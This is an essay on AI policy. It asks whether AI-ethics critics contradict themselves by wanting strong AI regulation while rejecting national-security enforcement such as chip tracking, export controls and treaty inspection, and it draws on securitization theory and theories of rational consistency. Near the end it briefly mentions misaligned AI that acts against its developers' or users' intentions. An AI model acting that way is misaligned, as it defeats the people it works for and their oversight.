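# Are AI-ethics critics consistent in wanting strong AI regulation while rejecting securitized enforcement?

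## Who the ethics critics are and what securitized enforcement means

"Ethics critics" is a loose name for researchers and advocates who focus first on AI's present harms, corporate power and rights, and who distrust talk of superintelligence (AI that would far surpass human abilities). Many of them want the state to act hard against large technology firms. Many also object to securitized enforcement, which means enforcing AI rules with national-security powers, such as tracking computer chips, restricting exports, or inspecting foreign data centers under threat of sanctions. Their opponents call this contradictory, arguing that a binding limit on AI development would need the powers these critics reject. Whether that charge is fair depends a good deal on which critics it targets and on what counts as a security power.

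### The critics

Timnit Gebru is probably the best known of them. A computer scientist, she co-led Google's ethical-AI team until 2020, when she co-wrote a paper on large language models, the systems behind chatbots. The paper traced the models' biases to a choice to put speed ahead of safety. Gebru refused a demand to take her name off it and lost her job. According to a TIME profile, she says Google fired her, while Google says she resigned. A year later she founded the Distributed AI Research Institute, or DAIR. DAIR's founding announcement, *Timnit Gebru Launches Independent AI Research Institute* (2021), presents the institute as a counter to the largest technology firms' influence on AI research and deployment.

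The MacArthur Foundation, in *The Distributed Artificial Intelligence Research Institute*, a page on its 2025 grant, describes DAIR as believing that AI is not inevitable, that its harms are preventable, and that it can do good if a wider range of people shape it. Some of DAIR's research is about the poorly paid workers, many of them in the Global South, on whom the AI industry relies. Gebru has also studied the beliefs of people trying to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), usually meaning AI that matches people across most kinds of mental work. With Émile P. Torres, she coined the acronym TESCREAL for a cluster of those beliefs, including transhumanism and longtermism. The two argue that such beliefs lead people to tolerate almost anything, including poverty and inequality, that makes safe AI slightly more likely.

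Emily Bender, a linguist at the University of Washington, co-wrote the paper over which Gebru lost her job. Alex Hanna, a sociologist, also worked on Google's ethical-AI team, and an interview in Communications of the ACM lists her as DAIR's director of research. Bender and Hanna later wrote *The AI Con* (2025), which criticizes inflated claims about AI. Meredith Whittaker, another former Google employee, co-founded the AI Now Institute, which does policy research on the power of the technology industry, and later became president of the foundation behind the encrypted messaging app Signal. AlgorithmWatch, a European non-profit that investigates automated decision-making, published *How “existential risk” became the AI industry’s most successful strategy*, which compares the heads of the big AI companies with those of the tobacco industry. The piece does not allege a plot, and suggests the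 executives more likely saw how well the story of existential risk worked and pushed ahead with it.

AI-safety advocates start from a different fear, that people will lose control of AI systems more capable than themselves. In *Views on AI aren't binary — they're plural*, Bristow, Thorburn and Acosta-Navas (2023) think the two groups disagree partly because safety advocates generally expect that someone will eventually build agents nobody can control, while ethics critics put the probability near zero for the foreseeable future. When weighing harms, safety advocates also tend to count everyone's interests equally, including those of future generations, while the critics tend to give priority to people who already carry the heaviest burdens.

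The same three authors reasonably warn against taking the two camps too literally. People on both sides disagree among themselves about whether recent AI is a step change, how soon machines might do most paid work, and whether the concentration of power in AI companies is undemocratic. The usual labels are also loaded. "Near-term" suggests that discrimination will go away soon, and defining "safety" as only the avoidance of human extinction excludes the harm a biased policing tool does to the people it misidentifies. Arnold and Toner (2024), in *AI Regulation’s Champions Can Seize Common Ground—or Be Swept Aside*, call one group "ethicists," they say, for lack of a better term.

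The camps also do not split neatly over legislation. Transformer's *The “ethics vs safety” fight misses the real enemy*, by a self-declared member of the safety community, names Suresh Venkatasubramanian and Deborah Raji as people who accuse that community of distracting from present harms. Yet the article says both camps backed the EU's AI Act and President Biden's 2023 executive order on AI. Its author was arguing for an alliance and had reason to stress the agreement, but Bristow and colleagues also find that the two groups support many of the same proposals. Wanting regulation therefore does not distinguish the ethics critics from the safety community, and a position held by one ethics critic cannot be assumed to be shared by the rest.

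### Securitization

The term "securitization" comes from the Copenhagen School, a group of international-relations scholars around Barry Buzan and Ole Wæver at the Copenhagen Peace Research Institute. During the 1980s, many researchers wanted to extend the idea of security beyond military matters to welfare, the environment or migration. In his 1995 chapter *Securitization and Desecuritization*, Wæver doubted that this was always an improvement. He argued that putting a problem in security terms evokes threat and defense and gives the state an important role in dealing with it. He treated the word "security" as a speech act, an utterance that performs an action, as a promise does. When an official utters it, the state claims "a special right to use whatever means are necessary" to block the development in question. Wæver quotes Hobbes making a similar argument, that a sovereign who has a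 right to the end of peace and defense also has a right to the means and judges what those means are.

Buzan, Wæver and Jaap de Wilde developed this into a fuller theory in *Security: A New Framework for Analysis* (1998). Critical Legal Thinking's *Key Concept* (2025) describes the process. A securitizing actor, usually someone with authority such as a minister, declares that something valued faces a threat to its survival. This "referent object" is usually the state, but it can be an industry, a national identity or the planet's climate. If an audience, either the general public or other members of the elite, accepts the declaration, exceptional measures that would not have passed under the normal rules become legitimate. If the audience rejects it, the actor has made only a "securitizing move", a failed attempt.

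The definition of securitization does not depend on whether the threat is real. Traffic accidents kill far more people each year than terrorists do, yet since September 2001 governments have securitized terrorism, with surveillance programs and suspended civil rights, and have left road deaths to ordinary policy. The 1998 book distinguishes issues that the state ignores, issues that have entered public policy and so require government decisions and money, and securitized issues, which someone has lifted above the established rules. Ordinary policy can still be strong, since a government can tax, prosecute or prohibit within those rules.

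The Copenhagen School prefers to move issues out of emergency mode and back into normal political bargaining. Hansen (2012), in *Reconstructing desecuritisation*, quotes the 1998 book's view that this is the better "long-range option". Critics of the school answer that some dangers are grave enough to deserve emergency treatment, and their usual example is climate change. Someone who expects AI to escape human control can say the same about AI. Stritzel (2007) argues that the theory's central concepts are too vague and in tension with each other. Later scholars, often grouped as the Paris School, hold that securitization also happens without dramatic speech, through routine bureaucratic work and surveillance technology. This matters for AI because a registry of advanced chips would operate quietly for years without resembling a state of emergency.

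### The theory applied to AI

In *The Securitization of Artificial Intelligence*, Ulloa Ruiz and Bas Graells (2025) applied securitization theory to the United States. They tagged passages in twenty-five texts from government bodies, technical organizations and news outlets with thirty codes, such as "threat", "adversary" and "regulation". They found two ways of talking about AI as a security matter. Threat-based talk names an enemy and justifies exceptional measures, including secrecy. Risk-based talk describes conditions that could lead to harm and justifies precautions and safety margins. They distinguished both from normal politics, where a government trades one good against another.

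The contrast is clearest in two official documents. In a 2019 report by the National Security Commission on Artificial Intelligence, which advised the president and Congress, "militarization" made up 10.67 percent of all codings and "regulation" 3.34 percent. The report mentions China 696 times. In Biden's 2023 executive order, "militarization" made up 1.60 percent and "regulation" 20.32 percent. A national-security commission can be expected to write about national security, and twenty-five texts are a small sample. Still, the two documents show that one government can emphasize the militarization of AI in one text and its regulation in another within a few years.

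Some of the texts present humanity, rather than a particular state, as the thing under threat. Ulloa Ruiz and Bas Graells call this macrosecuritization. Their clearest case is the Center for AI Safety's one-sentence statement from 2023, which ranked the risk of extinction from AI alongside pandemics and nuclear war. Hobson (2023), in *Existential security*, discusses a scholar, Sears, who uses the Copenhagen theory almost as a planning tool, starting with human-made threats to humanity and then identifying the exceptional measures that would protect it. Ulloa Ruiz and Bas Graells go further and count even news articles that dismiss extinction risk among the texts that treat humanity as the threatened object. That seems a stretch, because the passage they quote is an appeal to policymakers for appropriate rules on real risks. That is ordinary politics in the Copenhagen School's terms, and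 it is roughly how an ethics critic talks.

Their most useful claim is about where normal politics ends and securitization begins. The 2023 order made developers report on the training and testing of models above a certain threshold. They argue that such duties fit within normal politics, since drug makers and aircraft builders have similar ones. But they think someone would probably have to securitize AI before the government or an international agency could register, monitor and control every AI system above some level of capability. This is their judgment and does not come from their coding. It is also open to question, because regulators of medicines and aircraft go beyond collecting reports and approve products before sale, under ordinary statutes.

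How easily an audience would accept such a system may depend on its experience with the technology. *High vs. Low AGI* (2025) argues that people who work with familiar commercial AI have concrete experience that competes with abstract stories of threat. Where nobody has such experience, the same stories meet little resistance. The paper counts American visa limits on Chinese AI researchers as one measure that already rests on successful securitization.

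Other scholars use "securitized" much more broadly. Guo and Zhang (2026), in *From Abstract Threats to Institutional Realities*, mapped which terms occur together in official texts from the EU, the United States and China between 2023 and 2025. They treat AI as securitized in all three places and ask how each government responds. In the European texts, the most influential terms were "conformity assessment", "notified body" (an organization that certifies products) and "quality management". On this usage, product certification counts as a result of securitization. The term would then cover almost every AI rule, so the dispute over the ethics critics needs a narrower definition.

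### Security powers and ordinary powers

Securitized enforcement means enforcing AI rules through national-security powers. The main instruments work on computing power, which people in the field call "compute", and on relations between states:

- Compute monitoring: a government or international body keeps track of who holds advanced AI chips and what large training runs they carry out, perhaps with the help of intelligence agencies.
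- Export controls: a government forbids firms to sell listed chips, machines or software abroad without a license.
- Treaty inspection: states agree to let foreign or international officials visit data centers and chip factories to check that they are keeping an agreement.
- Sanctions or force: states punish a violator by cutting off its trade or finance, or in the last resort attack the facility.

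An ordinary regulator has other tools, and it uses them mostly on firms within reach of its own courts:

- Court orders: a judge tells a firm to stop a practice, hand over records or withdraw a product, and can punish it for disobedience.
- Fines: an agency or court makes the firm pay for a breach, within limits that a statute sets.
- Audits: outside examiners check a firm's systems and procedures against a standard.
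- Product approval: a firm has to show that a product meets legal requirements before it may sell it.

Arnold and Toner propose audits as a policy both camps could support. The US government could require outside auditors to certify at least some of the AI systems its agencies buy, and create a body to supervise those auditors, as it has for the accountants of public companies. They also propose public tracking of AI incidents, disclosure of training data and test results, and clear rules on who pays when AI causes harm.

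An instrument is securitized when the state invokes national security and claims more secrecy, or more freedom from the usual checks, than a consumer-protection agency could. The daily work can still be ordinary administration. An office processes the forms for export licenses, a firm that ignores the rules may have to pay a fine, and customs officials record chip shipments as part of their routine work. An instrument can therefore move between the two lists when a government changes the law it rests on, even if the people who administer it carry on much as before.

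### Development caps and conduct rules

Rules on AI also differ in what they restrict. A development cap is a binding limit on how capable an AI system anyone may build or how much computing power they may use to train it. A conduct rule governs what a firm may do with data, products or workers, however capable its models are.

The best-known proposal for something like a cap came in March 2023, when the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit concerned with catastrophic risks, published an open letter. It asked all AI laboratories to stop training systems "more powerful than GPT-4", then OpenAI's newest model, for at least six months. More than 30,000 people signed. According to Bristow and colleagues, researchers on the ethics side objected that the letter focused on speculative risks and passed over harms that the industry was already causing. The letter had no legal force, but a law with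 the same terms would be a temporary development cap. A laboratory that trained a more powerful model would break that law even if it paid its workers well, obtained its data lawfully and never released the model.

The European Union's Platform Work Directive is an example of a conduct rule. DAIR describes it as aiming to better protect data workers on digital platforms, who, among other tasks, label the images and text from which AI systems learn. A platform has the same duties to these workers whether their labels are used for a spam filter or the most powerful model in the world, and the directive does not limit how large a model a company may build.

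Enforcing the two kinds of rule requires different evidence. An inspector who suspects a breach of the directive can ask for contracts and pay records, and the workers can complain. Enforcing a cap requires finding out how capable a model is or how much computation went into it, possibly before anyone outside the company has used it.

A compute threshold is an amount of training computation, counted in floating-point operations (FLOP, single steps of computer arithmetic). A law can use the threshold as a cap by forbidding training above it, or it can only require developers to report such training, as Biden's order did until President Trump revoked it in January 2025. A reporting duty like this fits neither definition well, because it applies only to very large models but doesn't limit their size.

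## The charge of inconsistency, stated as an argument

The charge against the ethics critics has three premises and a conclusion:

1. Ethics critics want a binding limit on AI development.
2. Any such limit needs compute monitoring, export controls and a treaty that states can enforce.
3. Ethics critics reject those instruments.
4. Therefore, their demands do not fit together.

This version of the argument is a reconstruction. Various writers have published complaints that resemble parts of it, but there seems to be no standard statement of the whole.

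The phrase "a binding limit on AI development" is also ambiguous. It could mean a development cap or any strict rule for AI companies, including a conduct rule. Premise one is easier to believe if the phrase covers conduct rules, but premise two is easier to believe if it covers only caps. The argument fails if the meaning changes between premises, so "limit" has to mean a cap throughout. Some critics may not want a cap. Alex Hanna, for instance, said on the podcast Mystery AI Hype Theater 3000 in May 2026 that the eminent scientists now warning of extinction had got "lost in the sauce".

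### The charge in print

The closest published version of this charge comes from Dean Ball, a former AI adviser to the Trump administration, though he was arguing with people other than AI-ethics critics. In late 2025 the Future of Life Institute published a statement calling for a ban on developing superintelligence until there is "broad scientific consensus" that it can be done safely and "strong public buy-in". According to *New Statement Calls For Not Building Superintelligence For Now*, a post in the newsletter thezvi, Ball objected that any workable form of the policy "would not feel nice to sign". In the post's interpretation, Ball thinks that only a global organization with practically unchecked power could enforce the ban, and that such an organization would be worse than the danger it was meant to prevent.

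That is a strong form of premise two. But Ball's targets were the signatories, among them the AI researchers Yoshua Bengio and Geoffrey Hinton. He accused them of failing to face up to what enforcement would involve, not of rejecting enforcement.

Complaints about the political left come closer to targeting the ethics critics but don't address enforcement. Transformer's *The left is missing out on AI* argues that the left has refused to take the technology seriously, and attributes much of this attitude to Emily Bender's view that language models cannot understand anything. It quotes Joshua Achiam of OpenAI, who wrote that the left had "completely abdicated" its role in discussing humanity's long-term future. Compact's *AI and the Crisis of ‘Classical Liberalism’* complains that progressive critics of AI often offer little more than "irritable mental gestures".

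The Transformer article even counts against premise one. It argues that people who think AI is fake will conclude that the only thing to do is dispel the myth. Someone who believes that has no reason to want a development cap, so refusing to enforce one is not inconsistent. Compact gives the premise a little more support by noting that calls for moratoria now come more often from left-wing politicians, such as Bernie Sanders, who proposed a moratorium on data centers. But a senator's proposal is weak evidence about Gebru's or Bender's views.

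### Four meanings of "inconsistent"

People who call a political position inconsistent may mean at least four things. These are easier to tell apart in the case of a legislator who wants the state to stop tax evasion but refuses to let tax inspectors read anyone's bank records without a warrant.

Two claims are **logically contradictory** if they cannot both be true. The legislator's demands do not contradict each other, since warrants, audits and reports from employers might be enough to catch evaders. Kiesewetter and Worsnip's *Structural Rationality* describes someone who believes that he is a great cook, that great cooks never overcook eggs, and that he has overcooked the eggs. Any two of these beliefs could be true together, but all three could not. Likewise, the legislator's position would be impossible to satisfy only if it included the further belief that nothing except warrantless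 access can stop evasion.

A person is **means-end incoherent** if she intends an end, believes that a certain means is necessary for it, and refuses that means. The legislator would be incoherent in this way if she believed that the means she rejects is necessary for the end she wants, and still insisted on both demands.

The charge of a **double standard** is that someone treats similar cases differently. If the legislator let inspectors read welfare claimants' bank records without a warrant, but not business owners' records, she would have to name a relevant difference between the two groups. Small Wars Journal (2026) published a charge of this kind against Anthropic, the company that makes the Claude models. It argued that Anthropic cannot claim moral authority over military uses of its technology while speeding up the loss of civilian jobs that its own chief executive has predicted: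 "The virtue is selective." An ethics critic would be open to the same complaint if she welcomed a surprise search of a company's offices in a competition case but objected to an identical search, under the same judge, to enforce a limit on computing power.

The legislator's program may simply be incomplete. She may not have worked out how inspectors would find money hidden abroad, but she can fill that gap. Max Tegmark, a physicist who defended the superintelligence statement against Ball, argued that people were right to call for a ban on child labor before anyone had defined "child" or "labor". According to thezvi, Ball replied that child-labor rules are far easier to put into practice. He has a point, because a factory inspector can see a child at a machine, while a training run in another country may be invisible. That makes the missing part of the program harder to write, but it does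 not make the call for a ban irrational.

The three-premise argument is mainly a charge of means-end incoherence. Opponents say that the critics want strong AI regulation but reject the securitized enforcement that would produce it. Whether the charge succeeds depends on what means-end coherence requires.

### What means-end coherence requires

The philosopher John Broome gives an exact formula. According to Broome (2005), in *Have We Reason to Do as Rationality Requires?*, a person has to intend a means if all of the following are true of her at the same time:

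- She intends the end.
- She believes that the end will come about only if the means does.
- She believes that the means will come about only if she herself intends it.

The last condition covers cases where someone believes the necessary means will come about anyway. For example, a queen who is getting up at five to feed her corgis believes she will be awake at six, so she does not need a separate intention to be awake then to catch her plane. Similarly, an ethics critic who expected governments to track chips anyway, for military reasons, could want a cap without calling for chip tracking. But she could not coherently campaign to abolish the tracking if she thought the cap depended on it.

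The condition about belief weakens the charge more. Broome points out that someone can be entirely rational in refusing a means that is in fact necessary if she does not believe it is necessary and has no evidence that it is. She can also rationally refuse a means she thinks would work, as long as she sees another way. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Instrumental Rationality* (2013) gives the example of a person who intends to go to Alaska and knows that a flight would get her there. She can coherently refuse to fly if she plans to go by sea.

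The argument therefore has a gap. Premise two is that a cap needs securitized enforcement, but the conclusion follows only if the critics believe this. A legislator who trusts warrants and audits to stop tax evasion is consistent even if she is wrong about them. Her opponent may reply that the evidence is so plain that she must be ignoring it. That could be true, but then he is accusing her of misjudging how enforcement works, and he needs evidence about enforcement to show it.

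Which means are necessary also depends on how strictly someone defines the end. If stopping tax evasion means collecting every unpaid dollar, perhaps only total surveillance would do. If it means keeping evasion at a tolerable level, warrants may be enough. Likewise, someone who thinks a single unlawful training run could kill everyone needs a cap on AI to be enforced almost perfectly. Bristow and colleagues found that ethics critics tend to put the probability of uncontrollable AI near zero. Those who do want a cap can therefore tolerate some cheating, as is normal for most laws. The two sides may call for the same limits and still sincerely disagree about how much enforcement they require.

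A further difficulty is that the ethics critics are a loose group, while rules of this kind apply to the attitudes one person has at one time, as Broome (2007) makes explicit in *Is rationality normative?*. If one critic calls for a moratorium and another condemns export controls, neither has broken the rule. To support the charge, an opponent has to find one person, or an organization with a single program, that does both.

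A critic may also be excused for not choosing a means of enforcement yet. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes a new doctoral student who intends to earn the degree but does not yet intend to submit the final paperwork. She may trust that she will intend to when the time comes. Similarly, an advocate can call for a cap now and choose how to enforce it when a government drafts the law. This excuse does not apply to a critic who has already ruled out every enforcement method she thinks could work.

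### Claims about what the state ought to do

Most ethics critics cannot cap AI themselves, so they make claims about what the state ought to do. Their opponents could restate the charge using a principle that the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy calls Ought Necessity, which holds that if someone ought to do something, they also ought to do whatever is a necessary means to it. Suppose a critic accepts this principle and holds that the state ought to cap AI, that a cap is impossible without treaty inspection, and that the state ought not to carry out such inspections. The charge is then that the critic's views are contradictory, because they imply that the state both ought and ought not to inspect.

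The principle is disputed, but even a critic who accepts it has an answer. The encyclopedia gives the example of a college where any change of policy needs a unanimous vote, and the only way to get one is to kill an old don who opposes all change. Most people would conclude that nobody ought to kill him, and hence that improving the policy is not something anyone ought to do. In the same way, a critic who came to think that a cap required a worldwide inspection regime, and who thought the regime intolerable, could conclude that the state ought not to impose a cap.

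### The ways out

A person can also meet the requirement of means-end coherence by giving up the end. The standard example is a ruler who intends to stay in power and believes he can do so only by killing his rival. If rationality simply required him to intend the killing, he ought to intend murder because of his own ambition. To avoid this result, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, many philosophers treat the requirement as "wide-scope", meaning that it applies to the whole combination of attitudes. The ruler can then meet it by intending the killing, by ceasing to believe that the killing is necessary, or by giving up his intention to stay in power. Way (2012) adds in *Rationality, instrumental* that if the means to one of one's ends would be wicked, one ought not to take it.

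An ethics critic who held all the incoherent attitudes would have the same choices. She could accept securitized enforcement, find good reason to think that ordinary courts and regulators could enforce a cap, or drop the cap and keep her demands about data, labor and corporate power. The last choice would leave her with a coherent and more modest program.

The critic could also choose a softer version of the last option. Suppose someone could arrive on time by stealing her neighbor's car, but she won't do that and sees only a very small chance of making it by bicycle. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy suggests that she may keep arriving on time as a goal without strictly intending it. A critic who doubts that ordinary law could enforce a cap might keep the cap as a goal in the same sense, although she should then admit how unlikely she thinks it is.

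Not everyone accepts that these ways of resolving the inconsistency are equally good. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Problems for Wide-Scoping* sets out the objection that giving up an end looks more like escaping the requirement than complying with it. Dropping the belief that the means is necessary also seems less rational than the alternatives. This second worry is serious for the ethics critics. Someone who decides that a cap needs no inspectors only because she dislikes inspectors has removed the incoherence by wishful thinking.

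Dropping the cap may also require a justification. Christine Korsgaard thinks that choosing an end involves more than wanting it. As Wallace (2001) summarizes her view, a person who chooses an end accepts a principle about what gives her reason to pursue it, and thereby commits herself to the necessary means. If that is right, a critic who drops the cap must explain why those reasons no longer settle the matter. Korsgaard (1997), in *The Normativity of Instrumental Reason*, also argues that we can be rationally required to take the means to our ends only if we are also rationally required to have certain ends. An opponent who agrees with her cannot rely on coherence alone and must say something about which ends are worth having.

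Even if the charge of inconsistency succeeded, it would not justify chip tracking. A person may have reason to make sure that, if she has an end, she takes the necessary means. Broome argues that this does not imply that she has reason to take the means once she has the end, because she may instead have reason to give up the end. He compares the inference to a familiar fallacy about necessity. It is necessarily true that bachelors are unmarried, but it does not follow that a particular bachelor is necessarily unmarried, because he could have married. Broome is also agnostic about whether the requirements of rationality give us any reasons at all. Supporters of securitized enforcement therefore still have to defend it on its merits.

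### The same charge against safety advocates

In 2026 AI-safety advocates faced a similar accusation. Anthropic's contract with the Pentagon ruled out using its AI for mass domestic surveillance or for killing people without a human making the decision. The Trump administration demanded that Anthropic remove both restrictions, and the company refused. Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth then declared Anthropic a "supply chain risk", which threatened its business with government contractors. Many people who had called for public oversight of AI sided with the company. The venture capitalist Marc Andreessen wrote on Twitter that everyone who had been "in favor of government control of AI" was now against it.

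Rob Wiblin, a host of the 80,000 Hours Podcast who had spent years calling for more oversight, answered the charge in an episode recorded that March, *Are Anthropic and its supporters hypocritical, naive, and anti-democratic?* (Wiblin, 2026). He argues that the charge reduces a complicated question to a single scale, from less government control to more, when people also care what the government does with its control. He imagines a fire chief with legal power to close streets for public safety, who starts closing them at random and demanding bribes from anyone who wants to pass. Someone who supported the law can object to the bribes without hypocrisy.

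Ethics critics can use part of this reply. It refutes the crude complaint that anyone who wants strong state action against technology firms must welcome every kind. A critic can ask a competition authority to break up a company and still oppose intelligence agencies watching its data centers. A safety advocate who accepts Wiblin's distinction in his own case but denies it to ethics critics would be applying a double standard.

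The fire chief example is less useful against the three-premise argument. The chief abused a power he needed for his job, and Wiblin could condemn the Pentagon without giving up anything he wanted, because oversight of AI training does not depend on mass domestic surveillance. But the ethics critics, according to their opponents, reject the power itself, like a resident who wants fire engines to arrive quickly but would not let anyone close a street. That resident has to explain how the engines will get through, though she may have a good answer, such as traffic lights that the crews can control.

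Wiblin's second example fits the ethics critics better. He might think cities should decide what people may build, yet live under a mayor who blocks all new housing. The process he favors would then produce a result he thinks harmful, and he sees nothing hypocritical in weighing one against the other. An ethics critic may likewise favor an international limit on AI in principle, but expect the enforcing agencies to use their access for spying or military advantage. She has some political grounds for suspicion, since Arnold and Toner note that many people in the safety camp align with techno-libertarians or national-security hawks. But she still has to choose, and if she decides the enforcement powers are too dangerous and also believes no limit can work without them, she has decided against a limit.

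## Premise one: do the critics want a limit on AI development?

Premise one is true only of people who want a cap on AI development, and most of the ethics critics' published demands are about something else. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025), a proposal from the safety side, shows what a full-scale cap would look like. Scher, Abecassis and their colleagues wrote it at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a non-profit that has warned about superintelligence for many years. Under the proposal, a coalition led by the United States and China would restrict the scale of AI training and dangerous kinds of AI research. People would keep their access to current, safe applications, and the restrictions would last until development could go ahead without the risk of catastrophe.

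### What the critics have asked for

The critics' best-known joint statement was a reply to the Future of Life Institute's open letter. In *Statement from the listed authors of Stochastic Parrots on the “AI pause” letter* (2023), Gebru, Bender and two co-authors asked for regulation that enforces transparency. Companies would have to disclose their training data and model designs, and people would always be able to tell when they were looking at synthetic media. The statement also describes the race toward ever larger systems as a choice that companies make for profit and that regulation should shape. This is the closest it comes to calling for a cap, but it doesn't specify a size at which training should stop.

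Gebru returned to the subject that July at Truthdig's *What's Behind the Race to Create Artificial General Intelligence?* (2023), an online event with Émile Torres. An audience member asked which policies people should support if they were skeptical of a pause. According to the Truthdig transcript, she wanted companies to prove that they were not training on stolen data and to use data only from people who had opted in. She also wanted it to be harder for companies to exploit their workers. She thought that grand talk about the future hides the "mundane day-to-day stuff" that AI companies do like any other corporation, which agencies can regulate with their existing powers. She also distrusted the people behind the letter, pointing out that Elon Musk signed it and then announced his own AI company.

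These are conduct rules, though a strict conduct rule can slow development too. If companies could train only on data whose owners had opted in, they would have much less data and might give up on some of their largest models. But a company that bought enough data could still train as large a model as it liked. Checking whether an illustrator gave her consent also doesn't require tracking chips.

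AlgorithmWatch is harder to classify. In its position paper, *Focus Attention on Accountability for AI*, Müller and Spielkamp write that the organization takes long-term risks seriously, including those from highly powerful systems. But they object to setting priorities by multiplying even a 1 percent chance of extinction by a nearly infinite number of future people, because no present injustice can outweigh the result. The probability comes from polling experts about something unprecedented, so they regard it as personal judgment presented as measurement. They also think the method neglects slower routes to disaster, such as rights violations that erode democracy until governments can no longer cooperate against any threat.

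As an alternative, Müller and Spielkamp propose assessments of how AI systems affect fundamental rights, investigations of particular systems and workplaces, and "robust guardrails for the uncertain future". A guardrail could be a limit on development, but they don't specify one. They come closer when they complain that people treat the arrival of AGI as a given, rather than as a policy outcome that a society may promote or avoid like any other. A society that chose to avoid AGI would have to stop the companies trying to build it. Their position therefore allows for such a limit, though they don't call for one.

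The AI Now Institute's *Artificial Power* (2025) is mainly about concentration in the AI industry. It recommends clear bans on the most harmful uses of AI, limits on how firms collect and use data, and action against the market power of the largest companies. Action against market power changes the structure of the industry but need not limit AI development. For example, a competition authority could make a company sell its cloud-computing business and leave both resulting companies free to train any model they could afford.

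Limits on infrastructure come closer to a cap, because large training runs need large data centers. Sanders's proposed data center moratorium is the prominent American example. *Bernie Goes Down the X-Risk Rabbithole (with Dr. Nathalie Maréchal)* (Bender and Hanna, 2026) is a podcast episode about a panel Sanders had just held on AI and extinction. In it, Hanna was frustrated that he mentioned data centers and labor only in passing. AlgorithmWatch has investigated the spread of data centers into European communities, and Müller and Spielkamp criticize writers on superintelligence for ignoring energy and water. A moratorium on those grounds would slow AI training, but a company could still train on the machines it already had or build in another country.

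### Stopping work on AGI

Some ethics critics do want people to stop trying to build AGI. Gebru and Torres (2024), in *The TESCREAL bundle*, urge researchers to build well-scoped systems for defined tasks instead. Their engineering argument is that a system that should be able to do anything has no specification to test against, whereas a tester can check whether a speech transcription system does its job safely because she knows what the job is. Another problem is that nobody agrees on what AGI is, even though it is the stated goal of some of the best-funded organizations in the world, as Globaia's *A field guide to the ideologies behind the AGI race* notes.

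The philosopher Shannon Vallor makes a similar appeal in the announcement of a seminar at the Santa Fe Institute. She argues that the idea of general intelligence is incoherent and asks scientists to help strip it of legitimacy.

If researchers did what Gebru, Torres and Vallor ask, nobody would be working on AGI. In that sense they want more than the pause letter, which called for a pause of only six months. But they are asking a profession to change its norms, as doctors might agree not to perform a certain operation, and such a norm doesn't require inspectors. It may also achieve very little, because many of the researchers work for companies that exist to build AGI. An opponent can fairly call the program incomplete or unrealistic, but calling it means-end incoherent would require showing that Gebru or Vallor believes only securitized enforcement could stop the work.

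The charge of inconsistency might fit Torres best. It would apply to someone who called on governments to halt AGI but ruled out the force that a halt might require. Torres has a well-developed view on such force. Torres belonged to the longtermist movement for years and gave Truthdig's audience three reasons for leaving it. One was the history of utopian movements that turned violent. Many of them, Torres said, combined a vision of a perfect future with broadly utilitarian reasoning, and "if the ends are utopia, then what means are off the table?" Longtermists estimate that 10^58 people could one day live, and compared with that number, even the Second World War can seem minor.

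That argument was about building a utopia, but it also applies to preventing extinction. Someone who thinks that 10^58 lives depend on stopping a training run will accept almost any means of stopping it, including an attack on the building where it runs. Torres's warning is therefore a reason to distrust a cap backed by state force.

At the event, Torres did not ask for a law against AGI, but advised understanding the ideologies behind the AGI race. Torres's paper with Gebru addresses researchers. Torres would be open to the charge of inconsistency after also calling for a state-enforced halt, but could still reply that states can enforce many prohibitions without bombing anyone. The fear of utopian violence is a reason to reject extreme means, but it doesn't obviously rule out inspections under a warrant.

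| Author | Main demand | Does it cap development? |
|---|---|---|
| Gebru, Bender and colleagues, 2023 | Disclosure of training data and model design; labels on synthetic media | No |
| Gebru, in Truthdig | Opt-in data, proof that data are not stolen, protection for workers | No, though it could slow training |
| Gebru and Torres, 2024 | Well-scoped systems instead of AGI | Not by law; it asks researchers to stop |
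| AI Now Institute, 2025 | Bans on harmful uses, limits on data, action against market power | No |
| Müller and Spielkamp | Rights assessments, accountability, unspecified guardrails | No, but it treats AGI as something policy may avoid |
| Vallor | Scientists should stop using the concept of general intelligence | Not by law |
| Scher and colleagues (safety side, for comparison) | International limits on the scale of training | Yes |

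### "Never gonna happen"

Some critics think a cap would be pointless. On the podcast, Bender and Hanna played a clip of David Krueger, one of Sanders's panelists, who said he would be surprised if superintelligence took another twenty years. Bender said she would be surprised too, "'cause I think it's never gonna happen!" She described the AI agents Krueger fears as text-producing programs that somebody has connected to other software, so that random actions follow.

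Bender also objects to using a treaty. Sanders had compared an AI treaty to Cold War nuclear agreements, but Bender replied that governments in those agreements made promises about their own actions, whereas here they would be promising to regulate private companies. She has no need to propose a better treaty, since she sees nothing for one to prevent.

Her forecast alone does not show that a cap is unnecessary. In *Superintelligence is a Fairy Tale. But Chasing It Can Still Cause Harm*, Newport also denies that Anthropic and OpenAI can create superintelligent AI, but he thinks the attempt can do damage anyway. A critic who agreed with him might want to limit the size of training runs because of the electricity they use, or because a few companies are staking so much of the economy on them. Bender and Hanna come close to this view when Hanna says that the AI bubble will pop. She objects that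 Tegmark, who was also on the panel, seems unconcerned about the concentration of power in technology companies so long as they build something other than superintelligence. Addressing that concern would require reducing the companies' power, though, and limiting them to smaller models might not do that.

### The case for resilience

Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, two computer scientists at Princeton, give a fuller argument in the Knight First Amendment Institute's *AI as Normal Technology* (2025). They compare AI to electricity and the internet, which brought large but gradual changes. They are not typical ethics critics, but they share those critics' distrust of the idea of superintelligence, which they consider incoherent as usually understood.

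Narayanan and Kapoor first argue that AI spreads slowly. A new method may appear suddenly, but companies then have to turn it into products, and people have to reorganize their work around those products. Electric generators produced little measurable gain in productivity for almost forty years, until factory owners redesigned their buildings around production lines. Where mistakes can do serious harm, safety concerns slow adoption further. For example, a tool for detecting sepsis looked accurate in its maker's own tests but then missed two-thirds of the cases in hospitals. Narayanan and Kapoor conclude that AI's benefits and risks come mainly from deployment, and that regulators are right to concentrate on how people use it.

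Misuse is a harder case, because a criminal can use AI without first reorganizing a factory. They answer that a model usually lacks the information to tell whether a request is harmful. A request for a persuasive email, for example, could come from a marketer or a thief. Restrictions on the model will therefore either block honest users or miss dishonest ones. They think it is better to put defenses where an attack would happen, such as email filters, safer browsers, and checks on people who order dangerous biological materials. These defenses would also give some protection against misaligned AI, which acts against the intentions of its developers or users.

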